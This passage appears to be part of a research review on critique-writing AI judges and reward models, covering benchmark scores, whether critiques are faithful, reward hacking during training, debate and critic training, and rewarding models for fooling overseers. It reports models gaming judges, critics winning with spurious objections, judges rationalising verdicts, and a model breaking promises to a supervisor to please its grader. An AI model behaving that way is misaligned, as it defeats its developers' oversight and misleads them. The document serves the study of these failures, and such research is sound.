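| Critiques added to the answer | 97.5 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 87.3 |
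| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, best-ranked critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 90.5 |

Critic-RM's gains may come partly from cleaner data, since removing doubtful preference pairs also improved ordinary reward models. They cannot have come from a stronger critic, because the critic and the reward model began as the same model.

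The largest improvement was on Safety, at about 10 points. On Chat Hard, the two earlier designs gained only 1 to 2 points, which is five to ten pairs, and the better version of Critic-RM gained 5 points. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques hardly changed the Chat Hard results, though it helped on Reasoning. If a model overlooks the same problem each time it reads an answer, more critiques won't reveal it. Without the filtering, accuracy dropped, most of all on Chat Hard.

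Critiques again helped most when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the data, Critic-RM scored 77% to 78% on Chat Hard, compared with 71% for a reward model without critiques. Its overall accuracy with that tenth was also higher than the ordinary reward model's with all the data.

Yu and colleagues give an example of a critique correcting a ranking. For the prompt "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision," the better answer told a short story about a decision, and the worse one told a longer, more detailed story about fixing a software bug. The reward model without critiques scored the bug story higher, 0.56 to 0.27. Critique-out-Loud also scored it higher, and its critique described the story as clear and specific. Critic-RM's critique described the bug story as being about solving a problem, not making a decision, and Critic-RM gave it 0.07, compared with 0.97 for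 the better answer. The critique also included the criticism that the bug story was fictional, but the better answer was fictional too.

### Newer judges and harder tests

Reward models can score very well on Chat Hard without critiques. Nemotron-4-340B scored 87%, well above Critic-RM, though it is much larger and was trained on other data. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists a reward model with 27 billion parameters that reached 91%. However, that 27-billion-parameter model scored only 55% on the hard part of RM-Bench, and Nemotron scored 56%. RM-Bench is a newer test that controls for style, so that polish does not indicate which answer is better. *SteerRM* (March 2026) describes near-random results on the hard part as common among reward models. A high score on Chat Hard is therefore weak evidence that a judge can resist misleading answers in general, whether or not it uses critiques.

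*RewardBench 2* (2025) made the original benchmark harder by giving judges one correct answer and three wrong ones for most questions, so that guessing is right only 25% of the time. If a judge had an independent 80% chance of preferring the correct answer to each wrong one, it would pick the correct answer 51% of the time (0.8³). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses this format to test current judges, which are given all four answers in random order and choose the best.

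Judges that reason before they give a score have had mixed results on the newer tests. *Think Twice* (2025) compared many judges on the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Judges that wrote a critique before scoring beat ordinary reward models in some areas, but not consistently. Larger models trained to reason at length were better at noticing subtle errors in an argument. Small ones could do worse than models that don't reason at all. JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64%, below even the weaker ordinary reward models. The paper's own judges, which assess an answer and then reconsider it in a second turn, did well on all three benchmarks. The judges compared differ in size, starting model and training data, so the results can't show how much of any difference is due to the critique.

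## Does a critique show why the judge decided as it did?

A judge that writes critiques may pick the better answer more often without revealing why. Suppose someone asks when the Titanic sank. One answer gives the correct year, 1912, along with three paragraphs about the voyage. The other is a single sentence that gives 1913. A judge prefers the long answer and correctly writes that it is more accurate because the short one has the wrong year. But this judge nearly always prefers the longer answer, and would have done so here even if the long answer had given the wrong year.

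Three properties of a critique are easy to confuse:

- It is readable, or legible, if a person can understand its reasons and check them.
- It is correct if its claims about the answers are true and identify what matters.
- It is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually determined the verdict.

The Titanic critique is readable and correct but unfaithful. If a judge wrongly dated the sinking to 1913 and rejected the long answer for that reason, its critique could be faithful but incorrect. Consistency, meaning that a critique supports its own verdict, is a separate property. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check for it, and the Titanic critique would pass easily.

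### What an auditor can do with a written reason

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* calls critiques more expressive and interpretable than scores. An auditor who doubts the Titanic verdict can find the claim about the year, look it up, and correct it if it is wrong, which a bare score would not allow.

A critique can help an auditor choose between two answers even if it doesn't reflect why the judge preferred one of them. Its faithfulness matters once the auditor uses critiques to predict other verdicts. If a judge favours long answers but writes critiques about accuracy, a developer who reads 50 of them might conclude that it rewards accuracy and use it to train a model, which would then learn to write long answers. Correcting the judge's mistaken claims about accuracy wouldn't help, because its verdicts never depended on them.

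The objection to treating critiques as a form of interpretability is that any critique could be a rationalisation like this. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for systematically producing explanations that persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell that a critique is a rationalisation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured which steps in a model's written reasoning about mathematics problems actually changed its answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, the model wondered at two points whether it had made an error. The two steps looked almost the same, but one had no effect, while the other uncovered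 a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Judges that read the text picked out the influential steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the measurements would have allowed. The study used small models that were solving problems, not judging answers, but a critique written before a verdict is also written reasoning that precedes an answer.

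Judges evaluate explanations better when asked a more specific question. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were barely related to the explanations' fidelity. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 at distinguishing explanations whose changes would lead to approval from the rest. The other two judges scored 0.92 and 0.67.

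### Changing the case

An experimenter can test whether a critique shows why the judge decided as it did by changing the facts in an answer and asking for a new verdict. If the judge preferred the long Titanic answer because the short one gave the wrong year, correcting the year should remove its reason for that preference.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the experimenters edited the medical record so that the model's stated reasons no longer held. The most responsive model, GPT-4.1, changed its decision in only 65% of the valid cases, and a system called LLMMatch did so in 49%. A model that kept its decision may have invented its reasons, or it may have given real ones and left others out, for example by mentioning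 two of its three grounds for rejection. Either would mislead an auditor who took the list to be complete.

Another approach is to change something that should not affect the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models judge pairs of answers that carried irrelevant labels, such as a date of writing, and then swapped the labels. Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates. For Claude 3 Haiku, the change on creative writing was 71 points, again with no mention of the dates. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, yet their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points respectively.

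Counting mentions is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and points out that a model may repeat a hint and then ignore or reject it. But in the experiment on judges, only the labels were changed, so they must have influenced some of the verdicts. In those cases, a critique that didn't mention the labels was at least incomplete.

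Tapwal and colleagues looked at what happens to the explanation when the verdict stays the same. They showed judges two summaries of a document with correct labels, inverted labels, a meaningless badge or no labels. For cases in which inverted labels left the verdict unchanged, they measured how far the explanation had moved:

drift = (1 − cos(e, e′)) / 2

Here e and e′ are numerical representations of the two explanations, and cos measures their similarity. Drift ranges from 0, for identical explanations, to 1. Some drift is harmless rewording, so they also measured whether the explanation now sounded more like a description of the labelled source, and found substantial rationalisation of this kind.

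Their remedy was to have the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, and then score the summaries from those notes without editing the notes. This made both verdicts and explanations more stable, but it can't guarantee that the verdict follows from the notes. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict with the list in front of them. When the evidence conflicted and a judge still chose one side, its own list usually contained evidence for the other. The two judges with the lowest rates did this in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

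Tests with labels would also miss the fault in the Titanic judge, because they keep the answers, and therefore their lengths, fixed. To find it, an experimenter would have to add harmless sentences to the short answer and see whether the verdict changed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain reward models' preferences, and looks for reasons that a small edit can test in this way. Its prompt includes the instruction "Explain the reward model's preference, not which response is actually better."

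### Changing the critique

The most direct test is to replace the critique and keep the answers the same. If the verdict changes to match the new critique, the critique had some influence. A judge that writes its reason after its verdict, as PandaLM does, can't pass this test.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) carried out such a swap with a generative judge on 398 pairs of answers. The experimenters changed one criterion in the judge's instructions, recorded the resulting reasoning, and gave that reasoning to the judge with its original instructions. On average, the judge's preference moved by 2.75 in log-odds towards the answer that the changed criterion favoured, which is enough to turn a 50% preference into 94%. Changing both the instructions and the reasoning moved it by 4.58, so the reasoning alone accounted for more than half of the effect. However, people can't read this reasoning,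 because the judge reasons in a compressed internal form instead of ordinary text.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested the effect of readable text on a model's choice between two actions in a simulated household, a task close to a judge's. The experimenters inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 82% of the time, while a version trained on comparing actions followed it 28% of the time. The trained version chose correctly in 86.5% of cases with its own reasoning and 80.75% with none, so the reasoning helped, but the model got most choices right without it.

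These results are hard to interpret. The original model's choices depended heavily on the text it was given, which counts as a sign of faithfulness but also made it easy to mislead. The trained version may have checked the argument against the situation and found it wrong, as a good judge should. When the inserted critique is false, an unchanged verdict is therefore weak evidence of rationalisation.

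A critique may also influence some decisions more than others. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing an agent's reasoning had less effect when the model already strongly favoured an action. If judges behave the same way, their critiques matter most in close decisions and may have little effect on easy ones.

Deleting a critique is harder to interpret than swapping it. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting a model's reasoning short also removes information, so a changed answer may only be a worse guess. More generally, *RFEval* (2026) notes that no metric can perfectly separate faithful reasoning from rationalisation, because neither people nor machines can observe a model's true reasoning.

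### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Researchers have more often measured whether critiques are correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, asked how often a judge that picks the right answer gives a flawed critique. This happened in 44% of cases for a small open reward model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models solved mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

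These percentages cover only the verdicts that were right. The test used the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of preference pairs with human-written critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer that people preferred, 26% of its critiques were flawed. A critique counted as flawed if its main arguments did not sufficiently match those in the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this comparison for all the models, including itself. The method agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 45 of 49 critiques, compared with 36 when they asked Gemini directly whether each critique was correct.

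In one of the paper's examples, a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human reviewer also chose the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues explain the contrast with mathematics by the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one, but a preference judgement has only two. Suppose a judge finds the decisive reason in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 40. About 20 of the guesses will be right, so about a quarter of its roughly 80 right verdicts will lack a sound reason. If each guess had only a one in 1,000 chance of being right, as it might in mathematics, that share would be below 0.1%.

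Part of the contrast probably comes from the measurement. A mathematical solution is valid or invalid, but here a good reason counts as a mistake if the human reviewer did not write it down.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar measurement on three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro either wrote the reference reasons or combined them from several human reviews. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference.

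| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy on all three benchmarks, so accuracy did not reveal the difference in their reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's figures mean little, because it supplied the reference reasons and also decided what matched them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure on HelpSteer3 is 12% here, compared with 26% in the other study. The percentages depend so much on the reference and the matching that they are more useful for comparing judges within a study than for estimating how often critiques are wrong.

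### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Developers usually train generative judges by rewarding right verdicts, which also rewards lucky guesses and whatever critiques came with them. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the February 2026 paper that compared o3's reasons with o3-mini's, Binghai Wang and colleagues tried a reward that depends on both the verdict and the reasons:

R = v × (1/H) × Σ P(k) m(k)

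Here v is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and H is the number of reasons that human experts gave. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance. For the reason in position k, m(k) is 1 if it matches a human reason and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. The sum divided by H is called average precision.

Suppose experts gave three reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Then P(1) = 1 and P(3) = 2/3, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. The reward is 0.56 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the matches had been in the first two positions, the reward for a right verdict would have been 0.67. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the experts' reasons, so a single vague remark can't earn credit for several.

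The table shows how training affected the judges' reasons, in percent.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse, although the judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts whether or not their reasons were also rewarded. The researchers think this is because checking evidence takes effort and barely affects a reward that the judge can also earn with superficial cues. The gain on creative writing was small, so the training to give human-like reasons transferred only partly to new material. Rewarding the reasons also improved verdicts on harder tests.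 For a judge with 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge and reasoning.

The method needs human reasons for every training pair, and most preference data has none. Zongqi Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and used its predictions where no human critique existed. Adding this reward raised a seven-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints a higher average, 64.8%, which its seven scores do not support.)

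In October 2026, *EnGRICH* reported larger gains from 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper labels each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. With m points covered, u missing and e misstated, the critique's quality is

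q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one has a quality, q, of 6/9, or 0.67. The judge's reward is 1 plus a multiple of q if its verdict is right, and zero otherwise. If all its attempts at a pair are wrong, the judge tries again after being shown which points one attempt missed or misstated, but not the right verdict. The helpers are needed only during training.

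On seven benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 65.9% when it trained on verdicts alone and 69.2% with EnGRICH. A 12-billion-parameter judge went from 67.4% to 70.3%. The earlier method of predicting critique quality brought almost no benefit, averaging 66.3% and 67.2% respectively.

Rewarding critique quality also improved the critiques. Flawed critiques accompanied 17% of the larger judge's right verdicts, compared with 26% when the experimenters removed that reward. But agreement was only 19% by another measure, which also compares critiques with human ones on pairs that all the judges got right. A critique can apparently be counted as reliable and still have little in common with what a person wrote.

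### What agreement with people leaves out

These measures test whether a critique is correct by human standards, not whether it is faithful to the judge's actual reasons. The Titanic judge would get full marks, because any expert would mention the wrong year. A judge that was swayed by emoji and said so would get no marks, although its critique was faithful. Binghai Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but a mismatch with human reasons does not show that a judge has concealed anything.

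Training on human reasons might make rationalisations harder to spot, since the judge learns what a good reason looks like. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons in one experiment, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding right verdicts as well gives the judge an incentive to make the two agree, but they can agree even if the reasons didn't produce the verdict. The improvements in accuracy suggest that better reasons help judges decide. Confirming this would require swapping the trained judges' critiques and seeing whether the verdicts change to match.

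### Looking inside the judge

Researchers can also study a judge's internal activity, which does not depend on what the judge writes. For ordinary reward models this looks simple at first. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, starts from the formula for the score,

r = w · h + b,

where h is a list of numbers that represents the model's final internal state, and w and b are fixed. Since h is the sum of what each component of the model adds to it, the score divides exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf then tested whether these contributions matched the components' real effects, by swapping each component's activity between a better and a worse answer and measuring the change in the score. Across about 695 pairs, the average correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So a component's apparent contribution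 is no more trustworthy than a written reason until somebody intervenes to test it.

Interventions on generative judges have given clearer results. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) changed the verdicts of 41 judges by editing their internal activity. The edits were typically made a little over halfway through the model's layers, before the verdict could be read from that activity. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, simple classifiers trained on the activity also predicted human preferences better than the judges' stated verdicts did (76% against 63%), but on JudgeBench they were only slightly better (55% against 52%). The activity may therefore contain useful information that doesn't reach the verdict or, presumably, the critique. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used activity from before the verdict to predict whether reversing the order of the answers would change the verdict, but did not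 show that this activity caused the change.

Work of this kind could reveal that the judge in the Titanic example responds to length, which its critique does not mention. It would not give an auditor a factual claim to check, such as the year the ship sank.

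## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that uses critiques?

Training is a harder test for a judge than a fixed set of answers such as Chat Hard. The model learns to write more of whatever the judge scores highly, so the judge's consistent mistakes have a growing effect. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a type of error that the judge misses, and the judge scores those answers above all others. In a random sample of answers, this affects one verdict in 50. But if a developer has the model write 50 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will contain the error 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Training repeats this kind of selection many times.

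Reward hacking happens when a model learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward, so its score rises without the improvement the score is supposed to measure. Over-optimisation happens when training on an imperfect reward improves the model at first and then makes it worse.

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a very small model on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge about six times the model's size, which was given each solution but not the correct answer. On 200 problems kept out of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. At least 132 of the 182 answers it accepted after training were therefore wrong.

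This judge gave a verdict without a critique. More accurate judges generally stayed more reliable during training, but even the most accurate one accepted 16% of the small model's wrong answers at the start and 47% late in training. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators, who had no critiques, also accepted many more wrong answers after training than before, although nobody had told the model to mislead them.

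### The case for critiques and the case against

If a critic reliably exposes some type of flaw, the model can no longer earn undeserved reward for outputs with that flaw. A critic that trains alongside the model might also adapt as the model's mistakes change, which a fixed judge cannot do.

Critics make consistent mistakes of their own. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the ratings but add new ones, and that training on the new biases could make the model worse. For example, a critic that always objects to a harmless library function would teach the model to avoid it.

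A critic may also share the model's blind spots. Suppose 10% of a model's answers misread the question and another 10% confuse units. A critic that began as the same model catches 90% of the misreadings but none of the unit errors, or 45% of the flawed answers. If training then eliminates the misreadings, the critic will catch none of the flawed answers that remain. Its catch rate from before training is then no longer a guide to how well it works, even though the critic hasn't changed.

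The best-known critique studies did not test which of these effects is larger. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would compare models trained on human ratings made with and without help from critics, but they considered this too expensive. They assumed that if raters caught more bugs, the resulting model would be better. Ye and colleagues made a similar assumption about their reward models.

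### Does a critic improve a weaker judge's labels?

Training on critiques is unlikely to work unless the critiques first improve the judge's labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model also agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons.

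The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Strong model | Judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
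| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt, falling to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair when the prompt was simpler.

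Where critics helped, they reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution a more important mistake than rejecting a correct one, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. More rounds of argument after the first critique made almost no difference. Nobody trained a model on these labels, so the experiment did not test whether they would stay accurate once a model began to adapt to them.

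### Training the critic alongside the model

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges were four percentage points more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. This result concerns the judge's verdicts in debates and does not show whether a critic can stop a model from learning to exploit the judge.

The most direct test is in Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human raters. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

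In the debate version, training worked like this:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, writes a short critique of it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
5. The model learns from its rewards in both roles.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points).

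The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because developers need judges most when they have no answer key. Without one, they cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

The result depended on careful design. In early trials, the critic learned to exploit a weakness in the judge and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them, and they acknowledge that a word limit makes subtle errors harder to explain. In preliminary trials, using a critic that did not train alongside the model worked no better than using none.

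Some prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. Late in training, it rarely said a solution was right, whatever its prompt. The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. The same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge, so convincing this judge was apparently harder for it than finding the correct verdict itself.

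The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting the length of its replies. With this weaker judge, a single critique gave less protection. When the model could also reply to the critique, the model's accuracy came close to its level with one critique and the normal judge. So extra rounds may help more in training with a weak judge than they did in Elasky and colleagues' labelling experiment.

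The critics facing the weakened judge often made false claims, but they still improved the solver's accuracy. The paper also describes a similar experiment on easier problems, in which accuracy rose while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Critiques can therefore be useful in training even when they are unreliable for human readers.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that needs less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the group favoured the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, stronger selection for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate when the judge saw no critique, but more accurate when it saw one. Critiques also reduced this over-optimisation on formal proofs, though extra time to think helped the model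 more. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further benefit.

A fixed critic was therefore enough in Arcadia's experiment but not in DeepMind's. This may be because Arcadia's method treats each question separately, whereas a model in training can learn a habit that defeats the same critic on every question. Arcadia mentions this limitation.

Another approach is to keep training the judge. In prover–verifier training, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues introduced in 2024, a small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" model is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" model for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The verifier then trains on solutions from both models. This is meant to make the helpful model's solutions easy to check. Training the verifier requires problems with known answers, but no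 written critiques.

### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

A training method may look safe only because the model never found the overseer's weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* addresses this by rewarding the model for finding such weaknesses. The experiment uses sandwiching, in which a flawed overseer supervises a model on a task that a better-informed reference overseer can assess accurately. The model earned extra reward when the flawed overseer rated its work more highly than the reference overseer did.

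The task was a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. An automatic guesser then picked words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one, and the true score was the number of good words it had picked. The experimenters tested three kinds of flawed overseer. A lazy overseer ignored two good words, so it sometimes underrated a clue. A negligent overseer ignored two bad words, and a biased one underestimated how similar two bad words were to the clue, so both could overrate a clue. The table below covers the negligent and biased overseers.

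In the version with critiques, the model also listed the good words it was aiming for, and a second model, the critic, was trained to find faults. Suppose the clue is "ocean" and the model is aiming for "wave" and "ship". The critic might object that the guesser would pick the bad word "fish" before "ship". The overseer then only has to compare "fish" and "ship" instead of going through all the bad words.

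| Overseer | Critiques | True score, normal reward | True score, extra reward for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | No | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | No | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent | Yes | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | No | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased | Yes | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Critiques almost completely protected the negligent overseer, whose verdicts were 91% accurate with or without the extra reward. The biased overseer's accuracy fell from 72% to 65%, because a critic can draw attention to a bad word but cannot correct the overseer's opinion of it. Even so, the model's true score fell much less than it did without critiques.

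The good result for negligence is partly due to the experiment's design. With critiques, the overseer checks only the comparisons it receives, so ignoring some of the bad words no longer affects its work. A commenter on the study pointed out that the critic also has no reason to invent a convincing but false objection, because the most damaging critique always names the bad word that really does limit the score. Critics of ordinary text have far more ways to mislead. The experiment also used a small model from 2023, Llama 2 7B.

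### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some learned only from the scores, and others also learned from the larger model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three language models against these smaller judges on general requests.

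Every model trained against a judge that did not reason ended up severely reward hacking. The smaller judge used in training gave these models near-perfect scores, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger training judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained against reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from the reference judge too, which looked like a success.

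One of these models had learned to exploit a weakness that the reference judge shared, and it did so in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. Changing the reference judge's instructions did not solve the problem. The exploit also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's outputs to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a set of creative writing tasks.

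The judges' scores on a fixed test would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, one reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a judge that did not reason but had written scoring guidelines for each request scored 89.7. Training against the first produced models that the reference judge rated very highly, while training against the second led to ordinary reward hacking.

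Reasoning judges also led to ordinary reward hacking if they had not learned from the reference judge's own reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential. Learning from it may also have given the reasoning judges some of the reference judge's blind spots, which would make the reference judge a poor independent check on the result.

### Models that learn to follow the grader

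Training a model against an accurate judge does not determine why the model behaves well. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to do whatever its grader rewards will act alike as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

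The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's behaviour came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

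A better critic can stop a model from earning reward for bad answers. Højmark and colleagues did not study critiques, but their results suggest that this would not ensure that the model behaves the same way when it expects no critic, or one that rewards something else.

A separate reviewer that the model has not been trained to satisfy could help detect such problems. Trębacz and colleagues keep OpenAI's over-sensitive training checks separate from the code reviewer that developers see, mostly for practical reasons, such as the reviewer having to work out what a developer intended from incomplete instructions. Separation also helps because a model rewarded for passing one set of checks will tend to keep the mistakes those checks miss, and a different reviewer has some chance of finding them.

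That chance is smaller if the model and the reviewer have the same blind spots, as they may at OpenAI, where one underlying model does both jobs. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but they know of no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in human-written code and in Codex's code. If it began to find fewer in Codex's code, the comparison alone would not show whether the code had improved or its bugs had become harder for the reviewer to detect.

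## Do critiques help people notice flaws?

OpenAI built its critics to help people, and tested them with its own paid raters in 2022 and 2024. In both studies, people who had critiques reported more flaws. Most of the experiments did not measure whether they also judged answers more accurately, which is harder to establish.

### Listing the flaws in summaries

In the 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary that answered a question about a passage. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The researchers chose long ones because they expected critiques to make more difference there. Each question had three summaries:

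- one by the same model that wrote the critiques
- one by a person who did the task honestly
- one by that same person, with a deliberate flaw that was meant to be hard to spot.

Six raters worked on each question, so that each summary had one rater with critiques and one without. None of them had seen the passage before, and they had no time limit. Raters with critiques saw up to eight, starting with those the model scored as most helpful. They could click a critique to copy it into their own list and then edit it. All raters also scored the summary from 1 to 7.

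Raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unaided raters, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. They copied about as many flaws from the model as unaided raters found, so they must have written only about half as many as that on their own. They edited just 15% of the critiques they copied. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, but raters with critiques also reported more critical flaws and factual errors.

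A longer list could simply mean that raters had accepted false critiques. To check this, the person who planted each flaw looked at whether other raters had found it and judged whether their other critiques were valid.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
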